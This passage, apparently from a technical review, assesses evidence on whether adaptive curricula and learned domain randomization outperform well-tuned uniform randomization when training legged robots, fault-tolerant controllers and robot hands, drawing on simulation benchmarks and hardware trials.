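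A likely reason is that every level starts with a flat disc. A robot that falls soon after leaving the disc gets most of its practice on flat ground, just as an agent that crashes early rarely encounters a late fault. Policies trained with uniform randomization were almost as good as the others on flat ground, with 66% success against 68 to 69%.

DR-easy was weaker on the held-out suite, where steps ranged from 2 to 8 cm and slopes from 5° to 20°. Some training on harder ground, which DR-mixed included, helped on tests this far from DR-easy's training range.

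It is less certain that the last 3.3 points came from feedback. The terrain curriculum also moves from easier to harder levels and spends its time on a different mix of difficulties from DR-mixed. A fixed schedule would help separate these explanations, but none of the fourteen treatments follows one. For example, one run could repeat the difficulty changes recorded in another, using a new seed, which would keep the order and the mix but remove the feedback. Greater variety can't be the explanation, because the curriculum used only 256 terrains, while DR-mixed drew about 100,000 levels.

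Robust PLR also tests feedback, because it draws from the same full-difficulty levels as uniform randomization and then selects among them. It solved 45.9% of Go1's levels at d = 0.25, 11 points more than uniform randomization, while drawing easy levels without any selection gained 27 points.

### The other four robots

Each cell gives success on random levels at d = 0.25, followed by success on held-out terrain.

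| Robot | DR | DR-easy | DR-mixed | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5%, 52.5% | 90.2%, 55.4% | 89.9%, 58.5% | 87.7%, 58.9% | 90.5%, 57.5% |
| Go2 | 20.0%, 20.4% | 33.2%, 23.8% | 25.9%, 27.4% | 34.1%, 27.7% | 27.8%, 33.4% |
| Barkour | 20.9%, 22.3% | 59.5%, 28.3% | 36.4%, 34.2% | 60.1%, 42.8% | 54.7%, 38.3% |
| Spot | 14.9%, 9.9% | 14.1%, 8.0% | 16.2%, 11.8% | 16.5%, 11.9% | 17.4%, 17.1% |

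The terrain curriculum beat DR-mixed on held-out terrain by 8.6 points on Barkour, but by less than half a point on W01-TEK, Go2 and Spot. The Barkour results are the strongest evidence for the curriculum. On that robot, DR-easy did much better than DR-mixed on the random levels but worse on held-out terrain, so a team using random draws would have had to choose between them or search for a better mix. The curriculum matched DR-easy on the random levels and beat both controls on held-out terrain.

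ACCEL draws new levels from the same easy range as DR-easy, then stores and edits the ones that score well. It beat DR-easy by 2 to 10 points on held-out terrain for every robot, but did worse on random levels for Go1, Go2 and Barkour. The edits probably move training towards harder terrain, which helps mainly on harder tests.

Uniform randomization fell further behind when the terrain ranges suited the robot poorly. Gilewicz and colleagues set the ranges on W01-TEK so that full-difficulty levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for that robot, and there uniform randomization came within 7 points of the best treatment on both tests. The same ranges were far too hard for the other robots. No treatment solved more than 19.1% of full-difficulty levels on Go1, or more than 5% on Go2, Barkour and Spot. On random levels at d = 0.25, uniform randomization trailed the best treatment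 by 29 points on Go1 and 39 on Barkour. This fits the experiments on the solvable share, where the random baseline failed only when most draws were impossible.

### Counting the winners

Gilewicz and colleagues define a top group for each robot and test, consisting of the best treatment and every treatment not significantly below it. Of the 20 groups, the terrain curriculum is in 13, ACCEL in 11, DR-mixed in 7, DR-easy in 4 and uniform randomization in none. At least one of the two random controls is in 9, but on held-out terrain neither is in a top group except on W01-TEK.

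These counts can favor unreliable treatments, because noisy results can hide a real difference. On Go2, where some runs never learned to walk, a version of ACCEL that scores levels by learnability averaged 22.8% on held-out terrain and is in the top group. The terrain curriculum averaged 27.7% with more consistent runs but is not in the group.

One summary avoids this problem by setting each robot's worst treatment to 0 and its best to 1, then averaging the middle half of all runs. On held-out terrain, uniform randomization scores 0.33, DR-mixed 0.75, ACCEL 0.87 and the terrain curriculum 0.89. The 95% intervals for DR-mixed (0.71 to 0.79) and the terrain curriculum (0.85 to 0.94) do not overlap. On random levels at d = 0.25, DR-easy and the terrain curriculum both score 0.92. Across the five robots, feedback had a moderate benefit on unfamiliar terrain and no visible benefit on mild random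 terrain.

Spot is an exception to nearly all of this. All fourteen treatments were within 3.8 points of each other on its random levels, and training on easy levels did not help. The best treatment on Spot was a version of PAIRED in which the two agents also learn to imitate each other. It solved 23.2% of the held-out terrain, about twice as much as the terrain curriculum. The same version solved 0.2% of random levels on Go2. The rankings on the other four robots broadly agreed, but Spot's ranking was unrelated to theirs or even reversed, and it's unclear why.

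### Costs and limits

The terrain curriculum uses no steps for scoring, unlike the methods that store levels. PAIRED's second agent lengthened a Go1 run from 0.7 to 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, but PAIRED still solved fewer of Go1's random levels at d = 0.25 (28.9%) than uniform randomization did.

These runs are so short that tuning the random range takes little computing time. Trying ten ranges on Go1, with one run each, would take about seven hours. This weakens the argument that adaptive selection saves the work of finding a good range, at least when the simulator is this fast.

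All the results come from one learning algorithm with one set of settings, and from robots that can't see the terrain. A robot with a camera could prepare for a step before reaching it, and that might change which levels are useful. The benchmark's SFL stores levels the same way as robust PLR, instead of regularly screening a large random pool as the original method of Rutherford and colleagues does, so its results are weak evidence about the original.

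The budget was also fixed, and success on Go1 and Barkour was still rising after a billion steps, so longer training could change the order. The significance tests have no correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing 13 treatments against the best in each of 20 groups takes 260 tests, and a dozen or so could come out significant by chance even if no real differences existed. The benchmark used only simulated robots, and its ranking may not hold on hardware.

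### Learning progress on 600 tasks

Three other locomotion studies from 2026 propose new curricula, and two of them include a random baseline. In *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Li and Hutter (2026) choose tasks by learning progress, which they define as the change in a task's average reward since the last evaluation. The probability of choosing a task is proportional to exp(progress/β). If β is 10, a task whose reward rose by 10 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reward stayed the same. Unlike Portelas and colleagues' method, theirs gives a task less practice when its reward falls.

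The largest experiment combined five forward speeds, six turning speeds, five terrain types and four terrain difficulties, for 600 tasks. The learning-progress method succeeded on 80% of them within 1,500 training iterations. Most of the five baselines, which included uniform sampling, did not reach 80% within 3,000. Li and colleagues also report higher average rewards, but they compared rewards only on the tasks their own method had mastered, which favours that method.

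One baseline was a fixed schedule, which the benchmark did not include. In a test on flat ground, the schedule raised the top commanded speed at set times. The robot quickly learned to walk slowly, but its performance at low and medium speeds fell sharply once the schedule introduced speeds the robot could not manage. This is some evidence that feedback is better than a fixed schedule, although a slower schedule might have worked.

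Li and colleagues did not compare their method with an easy random baseline, such as random draws weighted towards low speeds. That comparison would be useful because, in the benchmark, a version of ACCEL that scores levels by learning progress finished within 2.4 points of DR-easy on both random levels and held-out terrain for every robot except Go2. This version reorders stored levels instead of sampling from a fixed list, so the result is only an indirect test of Li and colleagues' method.

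### Choosing paths across a map

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, select paths across a fixed map instead of terrains. Their method works in a loop:

1. The robot attempts random paths, and the method records which segments it completes.
2. A neural network learns to predict the chance of failure on any segment, given the shape of the ground.
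3. A search adjusts the waypoints until the predicted difficulty of each segment is moderate.
4. The robot trains on these paths until it does well enough or a set period ends, and the loop starts again.

On a map of platforms up to 0.6 m high, this raised average success at climbing from 39.57% with random paths to 94.54%. The random baseline stopped improving at heights of about 0.3 m. Its lowest obstacles were only 5 cm high, so it was closer to DR-mixed than to full-difficulty randomization. The 55-point gap is therefore better evidence for adaptive selection than a gap over DR would be. Still, a random path can cross several obstacles, and a baseline of paths over low platforms might have closed part of the gap. The comparison also measures training in policy updates, which appears to leave out the rollouts used to train the predictor.

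The adaptive curriculum lost most of its advantage over random training when its measure of difficulty became less accurate. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of the network that compresses the terrain into a simpler description, the network's prediction accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.3%. Success on 1,000 random paths fell from 94.6% to 47.4%, compared with 35.2% for random training.

On a second map, with steps, gaps, hurdles and a parkour course, random paths led to no successes on the hardest levels. The adaptive method averaged 84.25% after 50,000 updates, compared with 65.75% for a hand-designed curriculum. But the hand-designed curriculum averaged 86.5% after only 5,000 updates and then got worse, so stopping it early would have given a slightly better result than the adaptive method with a tenth of the training. The adaptive method clearly led when robots approached platforms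 from many directions, at 98.42% against 58.68%.

### Predicting unsafe contact

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) starts with the promote-and-demote rule. Once the rule has reached its highest level, a neural network predicts how much the robot will tilt, fold its legs and make contact with its thighs or shins after each moment of a rollout. The method then favours terrains and random disturbances where the worst few per cent of predicted outcomes are bad.

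The study's baseline is the ordinary terrain curriculum, not random draws, so it compares one adaptive method with others. In a simulated test weighted towards harder terrain, the safety method had a success rate of 95.2%, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary curriculum, averaged over six seeds. A learning-progress curriculum reached 93.8%, less than two standard errors below the safety method. On simulated stairs, with three seeds, the safety method beat the ordinary curriculum by 1.7 points, too small a difference to distinguish from noise.

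The safety and learning-progress curricula also trained on nearly the same terrain. Late in training, moving about 4% of one method's practice to other terrains would have made the two distributions match. If the small difference in success is real, it may come more from the choice of disturbances than from the choice of terrain.

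## Robots trained with broken joints and adversarial forces

The terrain curricula changed the ground under an intact robot. Other researchers weaken the robot's joints, push it while it moves, or change its mass and grip. Some report large gains over uniform randomization, but most studies either have no random baseline or use one with an untuned range. Random draws also often give better average performance than a learned adversary.

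Unlike rough ground, a broken joint also requires the robot either to detect which joint has failed or to use a single way of walking that works for every possible failure.

### A leg of varying strength

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to walk with one faulty leg. In each episode, they chose a leg at random and multiplied its motor output by a failure coefficient, k. The leg has no motor output at k = 0, normal output at k = 1 and 50% more than normal at k = 1.5. The robot receives no signal about which leg is faulty.

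Uniform randomization draws k from the range 0 to 1.5. The adaptive method, ACDR, draws it from an interval that moves as the robot improves:

1. The robot trains with k in the current interval, and the method averages its returns over several rollouts.
2. If the average exceeds a threshold, both ends of the interval move by 0.01.
3. The average then becomes the new threshold.

If the threshold is 800 and the robot averages 900, k shifts by 0.01 and the robot must average more than 900 before the next shift. The easy-to-hard version starts k at 1.5 and lowers it, while the hard-to-easy version starts k at 0 and raises it. As Okamoto and colleagues describe the settings, both ends of k's range start at the same value and move together, so the robot practises one severity at a time.

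They also tested a fixed curriculum, which the terrain benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues lacked. This curriculum raises or lowers k in ten steps of 0.15 at set times. They trained each method with five seeds and ran 100 test trials per seed, both on a healthy robot (k = 1) and on a damaged one (k between 0 and 0.5).

The paper presents its results as charts without exact figures, but the order is clear. Robots given adaptive hard-to-easy training earned the highest reward and walked farthest in both tests. Uniform randomization did worse than training with no faults, even on the damaged robot. Robots trained on the fixed hard-to-easy schedule earned more reward than those trained without faults but walked less far. This is possible because the reward includes a point for every time step in which the robot has not fallen, so a robot that hardly moves can still score well.

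The adaptive schedule's lead over the fixed one is the best evidence here that feedback helps, since both start at the same severity and move in the same direction. But the adaptive schedule also moved in steps a fifteenth of the size and could stop at a different severity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A fixed schedule with 150 small steps would be a closer match.

### An untuned range, and why hard-to-easy won

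Only a third of the uniform draws fell in the range that the damaged-robot test covered, and another third made the leg stronger than normal. Yet uniform randomization did better with less practice on badly damaged legs. When Okamoto and colleagues retrained every method with k between 0.5 and 1.5, its average reward rose, although training no longer included the damage in the test.

The original range was therefore a poor choice, and the result that random faults are worse than no faults applies to that one range. The adaptive method also improved with the new limits, so tuning the range does not necessarily close the gap.

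Training at a single fixed severity gave similar results. Of the seven training values, k = 1.4 gave the highest average reward across tests with k from 0 to 1, while 0 and 0.2 gave low rewards. Training with an unusually strong leg prepared the robot for a weak leg better than training with a weak leg did, much as easy terrain prepared Go1 for harder terrain.

This suggests why hard-to-easy training did better. An easy-to-hard schedule ends with the robot practising only with a leg that doesn't move, so it can forget how to walk. A hard-to-easy schedule moves towards a strong leg, and the fixed version ends close to the best single value. Okamoto and colleagues give a similar explanation, and their retraining supports it, because robots trained on easy-to-hard schedules also earned more reward when the schedules stopped at k = 0.5.

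The final severity can't fully explain the result, since adaptive hard-to-easy training beat all seven fixed values. Still, the result is weak evidence that training on other robots should start with the worst faults. A curriculum that kept some easy and some hard faults in every batch would avoid ending with only a useless leg to train on, whether it moved from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

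### Searching for the most damaging joints

In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Yang, Yang and colleagues trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve and a four-legged robot to walk to a target. During training, they searched for the combination of broken joints that hurt the current policy most. A broken joint stuck at a random angle, and its sensor returned zero. Unlike Ant, these robots received information about which joints were broken.

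The method alternates between training on one set of broken joints and searching for the next set. For the hand, which has nine joints, a search for two broken joints works as follows:

1. Break each joint alone, test the policy, and keep the joint whose loss does the most harm.
2. With that joint still broken, break each of the other eight in turn and keep the most harmful.

On the hand, the greedy search takes 17 evaluations, compared with 36 for testing every pair. The saving grows quickly with the number of joints. For five broken joints out of twelve, the greedy search takes 50 evaluations, compared with 792 for testing every possible set. But each evaluation may need several rollouts, because the joints stick at random angles. At ten rollouts per evaluation, one search on the hand would take 170 rollouts, while a random draw would take none.

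A greedy search can also miss the worst pair of joints to break. If two joints can compensate for each other, breaking either one alone does little harm, so the first step selects neither, even though breaking both would make the hand useless. Yang and colleagues accept this because they need only a challenging case, and they report that searching every combination did not substantially improve performance.

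Their policies handled most pairs of broken joints on the hand, both in simulation and on the real robot, while policies from ordinary training mostly failed. When they added random noise to the real hand's actions, their policy succeeded in 77% of 30 trials, compared with 10% for the policy from ordinary training.

The ordinary policy never practised with broken joints, and no policy in the comparison trained on randomly broken ones. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of choosing damaging joint failures from the benefit of practising with any failures at all. On the physical robot hand, the ordinary policy failed even with every joint working, so part of the gap there comes from the difference between simulation and reality.

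A random control would have been easy to run and might have done well. With 36 pairs, 3,600 random episodes would include each pair about 100 times. Searching is more useful when there are too many faults to cover.

Average success can fall even as the lower bound rises, so a rising lower bound doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that practice on the worst case also raises the average. If training raises success on the worst pair from 10% to 30% but lowers it by 5 points on each of the other 35, average success falls by about 4 points. Only an experiment can show whether practice on one fault helps with the others.

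### A second policy that pushes the robot

The search above picks a fault once and keeps it for many episodes. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained an adversary that chooses a new disturbance at every time step. In the simulated two-legged walker task, for example, the adversary pushes both feet in any direction, up to a maximum force. It observes the same state as the walker, and its reward is the negative of the walker's.

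The method, called RARL, trains the walker for a while with the adversary fixed, then trains the adversary with the walker fixed, and repeats. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. RARL's policies performed better under changes in mass and friction than policies trained without disturbances, and on four tasks they had higher average rewards even without disturbances.

The baseline trained in a single fixed environment, with no random pushes and no variation in mass or friction, so the comparison, like the hand experiment, doesn't show how much of the gain required an adversary. The study also gave both methods the same number of training iterations, but RARL collects additional rollouts to train the adversary.

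### Impossible faults and overcautious robots

The adversary's reward rises as the robot's falls, so nothing discourages it from choosing faults that no policy could overcome. Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary with too much force can always prevent the robot from succeeding. The worst-case objective then can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. If an adversary may disable all four legs, for example, every policy has the same worst-case result.

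Designers usually prevent this by limiting the adversary. Pinto and colleagues cap the force, while Yang and colleagues limit the number of broken joints and remove stuck angles that make the task impossible. Designers have to choose these limits, and finding a good one is much like tuning the range of a random baseline. Rewarding the adversary for regret, as PAIRED does, also discourages impossible faults.

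Even a survivable fault can also distort training. Suppose a fast gait covers 10 metres in normal conditions and 2 metres under the worst fault, while a slow gait always covers 4 metres. The slow gait scores higher on a worst-case objective. But if the fault occurs in one run in a hundred, the fast gait averages about 9.9 metres, so choosing the slow one loses more than half the average distance to guard against a rare event.

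One remedy is to limit how far the adversary can concentrate on the worst fault. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey, describes a version in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over conditions instead of a single condition. If every permitted distribution includes plenty of ordinary runs, the robot still has to perform well in them, and the resulting policies tend to be less cautious. The method of Monette and colleagues includes a bonus for spreading probability widely, which works similarly.

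A single adversary can also be too predictable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north. The robot learns to lean north, so it may fall over when the wind stops.

They found the same weakness in experiments. Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very poorly against adversaries from other training runs. They largely fixed this by putting some randomness back, training against three adversaries and drawing one at random for each rollout.

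### Adversaries compared with random draws

Vinitsky and colleagues also included a uniform randomization baseline, which Pinto and colleagues lacked. It varied the robot's friction and torso mass, while the adversaries added disturbances to its motor commands. The tests used new combinations of high and low friction on different body parts. The table gives the average reward over ten seeds.

| Robot | No disturbances | Uniform randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
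|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Uniform randomization did best on Ant and about as well as three adversaries on Hopper. It had some advantage because its training varied friction directly and the tests also changed friction. Even so, on Half-Cheetah it did far worse than training with no disturbances.

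The range was again responsible. Half-Cheetah trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value, and its policy became good on slippery ground at the expense of other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues used a range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead, uniform randomization became the most robust method. They conclude that adversary populations remove the need to tune the range carefully, which is an advantage when nobody knows the right one. But a population has its own settings to tune, including the number of adversaries. On Hopper, performance improved up to three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary had fewer rollouts to learn from.

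Later work improved the adversary. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) attributes RARL's instability to its value function, which predicts future reward without taking the adversary's behavior as input. As the adversary changes, the same situation leads to different rewards and the predictions become outdated. The paper introduces M2TD3, whose value function also takes the physical settings, such as mass and friction, as input. The adversary then searches for the settings with the lowest predicted reward.

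*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on five simulated robots, each with three variable physical settings. Every method used the same underlying learning algorithm, five million steps and ten seeds. The table scales scores so that training without variation gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0 | 0 |
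| Uniform randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case performance and uniform randomization had the best average performance, which is what each is designed to maximize. The choice between them depends on which measure matters more, as with the two tool-using agents in the example that introduced CVaR. RARL did worse than uniform randomization on both measures. On average, it also did worse than training without any variation, which fits the concern about overcautious policies.

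The worst-case scores are noisy, though. On the humanoid stand-up task, the standard deviation was over 3 for both M2TD3 and uniform randomization, several times the difference between their scores. On Half-Cheetah, uniform randomization matched M2TD3 even in the worst case. M2TD3's clearest worst-case gain was on Ant, where uniform randomization scored only 0.06.

The choice of learning algorithm can also affect which method ranks higher. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), uniform randomization had a better worst case than RARL on all five Ant, Half-Cheetah and Hopper tasks that varied two or three settings and had comparable published scores. But RARL used an older learning algorithm than uniform randomization did. When Zouitine and colleagues used the same algorithm for both, uniform randomization led on three robots and RARL on the other two, including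 Ant.

### Fault training in 2026

Recent studies of damaged robots often use a curriculum but test other parts of the design. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, to keep walking when a motor loses power. They draw the joint and the moment of failure uniformly at random, and only the severity adapts. At the start of training, a failed motor keeps 25% of its normal torque. Each time the robot follows its commanded speed well enough without falling, the torque that joint keeps after a failure drops by 1.25 percentage points.

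After 20 successes, the joint has no power. The severity never decreases after that, so feedback no longer affects that joint. Gravina and colleagues compared versions with and without a memory of recent sensor readings and found that one earlier reading gave most of the benefit. They did not train a version with random severities.

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged robot with an arm. It raises fault severity on a fixed linear schedule because uniform draws would include too few near-complete failures. For example, if remaining torque is uniform between 0 and 100%, only one draw in twenty leaves less than 5%. Drawing severe faults more often would solve this problem without a schedule.

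Their experiments suggest that robots cope much better with a fault when the controller has information about it. When one joint lost all power, the full system stayed upright in 80.8% of trials, averaged over six joints, compared with 52.5% for a version whose leg controller had no estimate of which joint had failed. Yang and colleagues similarly report that their training did not produce a successful policy unless the robot had information about which joints were broken. Part of uniform randomization's poor result on Ant may therefore come from the robot lacking this information, which better fault selection would not fix.

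Adaptive selection can help even less when there are few faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares network designs using only four conditions: no failure, failure of one front leg, failure of one hind leg, and failure of both hind legs. A uniform random draw would already give each condition a quarter of the training.

Ovinnikov and colleagues' safety curriculum selects faults from a much larger set. Besides choosing terrain, it stores random changes in friction, motor properties and pushes. When a change is due, it reuses a stored one 40% of the time, favouring those from episodes with high predicted risk. The ordinary terrain curriculum always draws new changes at random, so comparing the two partly tests fault selection.

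In the test weighted towards harder terrain, the safety curriculum led by 4 points. A version of PLR with the same store of events but a different score led by only 1.1 points, well within the variation between its six seeds. This suggests that reusing old faults helps little by itself and that the score matters. But both methods also changed how often the robot practised each terrain. A run that selected events by risk without changing the terrain frequencies would show how much of the 4 points came from the faults.

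## Adaptive randomization tested on physical robots

Most of the robot comparisons so far were run only in simulation, and the hardware trials with broken joints had no random baseline. A few groups have trained some policies in simulation with fixed random ranges and others with adaptive ones, then run both kinds on a real robot. The adaptive policies usually did better, but the fixed ranges used for comparison rarely suited the robot.

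Researchers also use randomization to prepare policies trained in simulation for physical robots. A simulator never matches a robot exactly, so they vary friction, masses, motor strength and delays during training in the hope that the real robot will behave like one of the variations. Testing on the robot then measures performance under physical properties that weren't sampled from a range the researchers chose. In simulation, they choose both the training and test ranges, so a policy can score well simply because the two are alike.

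### OpenAI's robot hand

In 2018, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Its researchers tuned the random ranges by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced a replacement called automatic domain randomization. Each parameter starts at a single value based on measurements of the robot, and its range then changes as follows:

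1. In some episodes, the method sets one parameter, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and draws the others at random.
2. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages the number of successes.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves inwards.

The policy also learns from the edge episodes, so the measurements need no separate rollouts.

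The table shows the average number of consecutive targets reached, up to a limit of 50. The real-hand figures come from 10 trials per row and include standard errors.

| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, original trials | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 |
| The same policy, retested in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 |
| Hand-tuned ranges, retrained for 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 |
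| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Automatic ranges, months of training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 |

The two policies trained for 13.8 days had the same network and settings. On the real hand, the one with automatic ranges reached almost five times as many targets. In simulation, the policy with hand-tuned ranges did slightly better, because the test drew from those ranges.

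However, those ranges were out of date. Both the robot and the simulator had changed since 2018, which is presumably why the original policy fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 when OpenAI retested it. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not retune the ranges for the new set-up, so the comparison shows that automatic ranges beat ranges tuned for a different one. When the hand-tuned ranges were current, they produced 18.8 successes, which is no worse than 13.3.

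Turning the faces of a Rubik's cube was much harder. With equal training, the policy trained on automatic ranges averaged 3.8 successful moves out of the 43 needed for a full scramble, and the policy trained on hand-tuned ranges averaged 1.8. Neither policy got halfway in any of its 10 trials. The well-known policy that completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials had months of training on a larger scale, and the researchers also changed the network and the simulator during that time. No fixed-range policy had the same training, so this result doesn't show how much the adaptive ranges contributed.

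OpenAI also used automatic ranges to train the network that locates the block in camera images. With about the same training time as hand-tuned ranges, the error on real images fell only from 8.53 to 7.85 mm in position and from 5.19° to 5.09° in orientation. The gain may be small because this network learns from labelled images. Every image gives it a useful signal, however strange, while the control policy learns very little from an attempt in which the hand drops the block right away.

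### A fairer baseline on a second hand

*DeXtreme* (2022) repeated the block task with the Allegro hand, which has four fingers and is cheaper. It compared a policy trained with manually tuned, fixed ranges to one trained with automatically adjusted ranges, running 10 trials of each on each of three days. The fixed-range policy averaged 10.0 to 14.8 successes per trial, depending on the day, and the automatic-range policy averaged 20.8 to 27.8.

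Over all 30 trials, the fixed-range policy averaged 12.2 successes and the automatic policy 25.1, with medians of 10 and 17. Much of the difference came from a few very long runs. Eight of the automatic policy's trials beat the fixed-range policy's best of 35, and one reached 112. But nine of its trials ended before 10 successes, compared with 14 for the fixed-range policy.

Of the three hand comparisons, this one is the best evidence that adaptive ranges raise success on hardware, but it has two weaknesses. The automatic policy trained for 60 hours and the fixed-range policy for 34, though this may not matter much because training with fixed ranges had levelled off after about 32 hours. The bigger weakness is that the automatic results come from a single policy, the best model. *DeXtreme* reports that policies trained with the same ranges but different seeds performed quite differently on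 the real hand, so the thirty trials, though enough to measure this policy well, are weak evidence of how a policy from another training run would perform.

Running more policies is difficult because the trials damage the robot. The Allegro hand's cables sometimes burned, it needed a few hours of rest after 10 to 15 trials, and its thumb had a loose wire during most of the experiments.

### Choosing within a fixed range

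*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) kept the ranges fixed and adapted only how often training used each part of them. (This method and OpenAI's are both abbreviated ADR.) A discriminator network is trained to distinguish rollouts in the default simulator from rollouts in one with altered settings. The sampler is rewarded when the discriminator correctly identifies the altered settings, so it favours settings that make the robot behave unusually.

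Mehta and colleagues tested two tasks on a Poppy Ergo Jr. robot arm. One was reaching for a point, with eight randomized joint parameters, and the other was pushing a puck, with two randomized parameters for how it slides. Five policies per method each attempted 25 goals under every condition, such as a slippery or a rough puck. The researchers describe the active policies as better than or similar to the uniform ones, with less spread between results.

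This design improves on the hand experiments by including several training runs per method and drawing from the same range for both methods, so a badly chosen range can't explain the difference. But the active method used roughly twice as many simulated steps as uniform randomization. For every rollout with altered settings, it also ran one in the default simulator for comparison, and these extra rollouts didn't count toward the limit of a million steps.

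Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, added goal selection to the earlier active method. One copy of the agent, Alice, reaches a position in the default simulator, and a second copy, Bob, tries to reach the same position with altered settings. Alice and the sampler receive more reward when Bob takes longer than Alice did. This method beat uniform randomization on the same two robot tasks, with four policies and 25 trials of each per condition. It did not beat the earlier active method on the pushing task, but Raparthy and colleagues had to use published results for that comparison because they lacked access to the lab.

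The choice of goals may explain much of this method's lead. The uniform baseline trained with a constant goal, and a version with Alice's goals but no randomization also beat it in simulation. The study doesn't include a run with both Alice's goals and uniform randomization, which would show what the choice of settings added.

### Fixed ranges that were too wide or too narrow

Newer methods learn a whole distribution over settings instead of moving the edges of separate ranges. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) maximizes the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, while keeping the policy's success rate at or above a chosen level, here 50%. The method predicts success under a wider distribution by reweighting the results of ordinary training rollouts, much like importance sampling in the driving tests, so it needs no extra rollouts.

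In the hardware task, a Panda robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 cm of a target. Training varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass and the friction in each joint. Each method had 30 trials on the real arm.

| Training | Success in simulation, full range | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Uniform over the full range | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
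| Automatic domain randomization | 30.5% | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR, an earlier learned distribution | 37.8% | 14 of 30 |
| Entropy maximization | 66.6% | 18 of 30 |

Entropy maximization clearly beat automatic domain randomization, which adjusts one edge of one range at a time and so widens 17 ranges slowly. Entropy maximization's lead over LSDR could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with uniform randomization is much less informative because all ten policies trained on the full range failed to learn anything useful. An engineer who saw a success rate of 0.02% in simulation would narrow the range before trying the policy on a robot. Tiboni and colleagues show that the widest range is a bad choice, but not that adaptive randomization beats a reasonable fixed range.

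*Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a Franka arm to insert gears when their exact position in its grip is uncertain. Its method, GoFlow, uses a neural network that can represent distributions of almost any shape, which helps when settings interact. For example, a robot might handle a gear that is too far left or too far forward, but not both. A separate range for each setting has to either include that combination or leave out some that the robot can handle.

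Curtis and colleagues report that GoFlow transferred to the real arm more robustly than the alternatives, including uniform draws from the full range. But they deliberately chose wide ranges in which many settings were infeasible. This choice favoured GoFlow, because in simulation the other methods got much worse as the ranges widened, while GoFlow declined more slowly. GoFlow also runs extra rollouts on uniformly drawn settings to update its distribution.

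In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) widen the randomization range of one group of parameters at a time. If the robot can't cope or gets worse at what it could do before, the method restores the last good policy and tries a different group or a smaller step. They tested the method on a real Go2, the four-legged robot from the terrain benchmark, with a locked hind knee, stilts on its legs or a heavy load. None of these changes corresponds exactly to a setting in the simulator, so they are a demanding test.

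Bai and colleagues report strong performance under these changes, but the fixed-range policy in the hardware tests had trained on narrow ranges. These covered only 3 to 4% of the range that the adaptive method was allowed to explore for motor behaviour, external pushes and shifts in the centre of mass, while the adaptive method reached 43 to 55%. In simulation, training on the hard ranges from the start failed, so the adaptive method beat both a very narrow and a very wide range. A range between them would have been a better baseline.

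### Less tuning as a separate benefit

An adaptive method can improve success or reduce manual tuning without doing both, although researchers often present these as one advantage. On OpenAI's block task, automatic ranges did no better than hand-tuned ranges had done on the set-up they were tuned for. But the hand-tuned result took months of work, and automatic ranges came close to it without anyone retuning them for the new set-up.

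The method saves more work as the number of parameters grows. Seventeen parameters have 34 limits, and an engineer who changes one limit may have to adjust others. Tiboni and colleagues replace most of this work with a single rule for what counts as success. It is much easier to decide that a box within 3 cm of its target is close enough than to guess how much the friction in each joint might vary.

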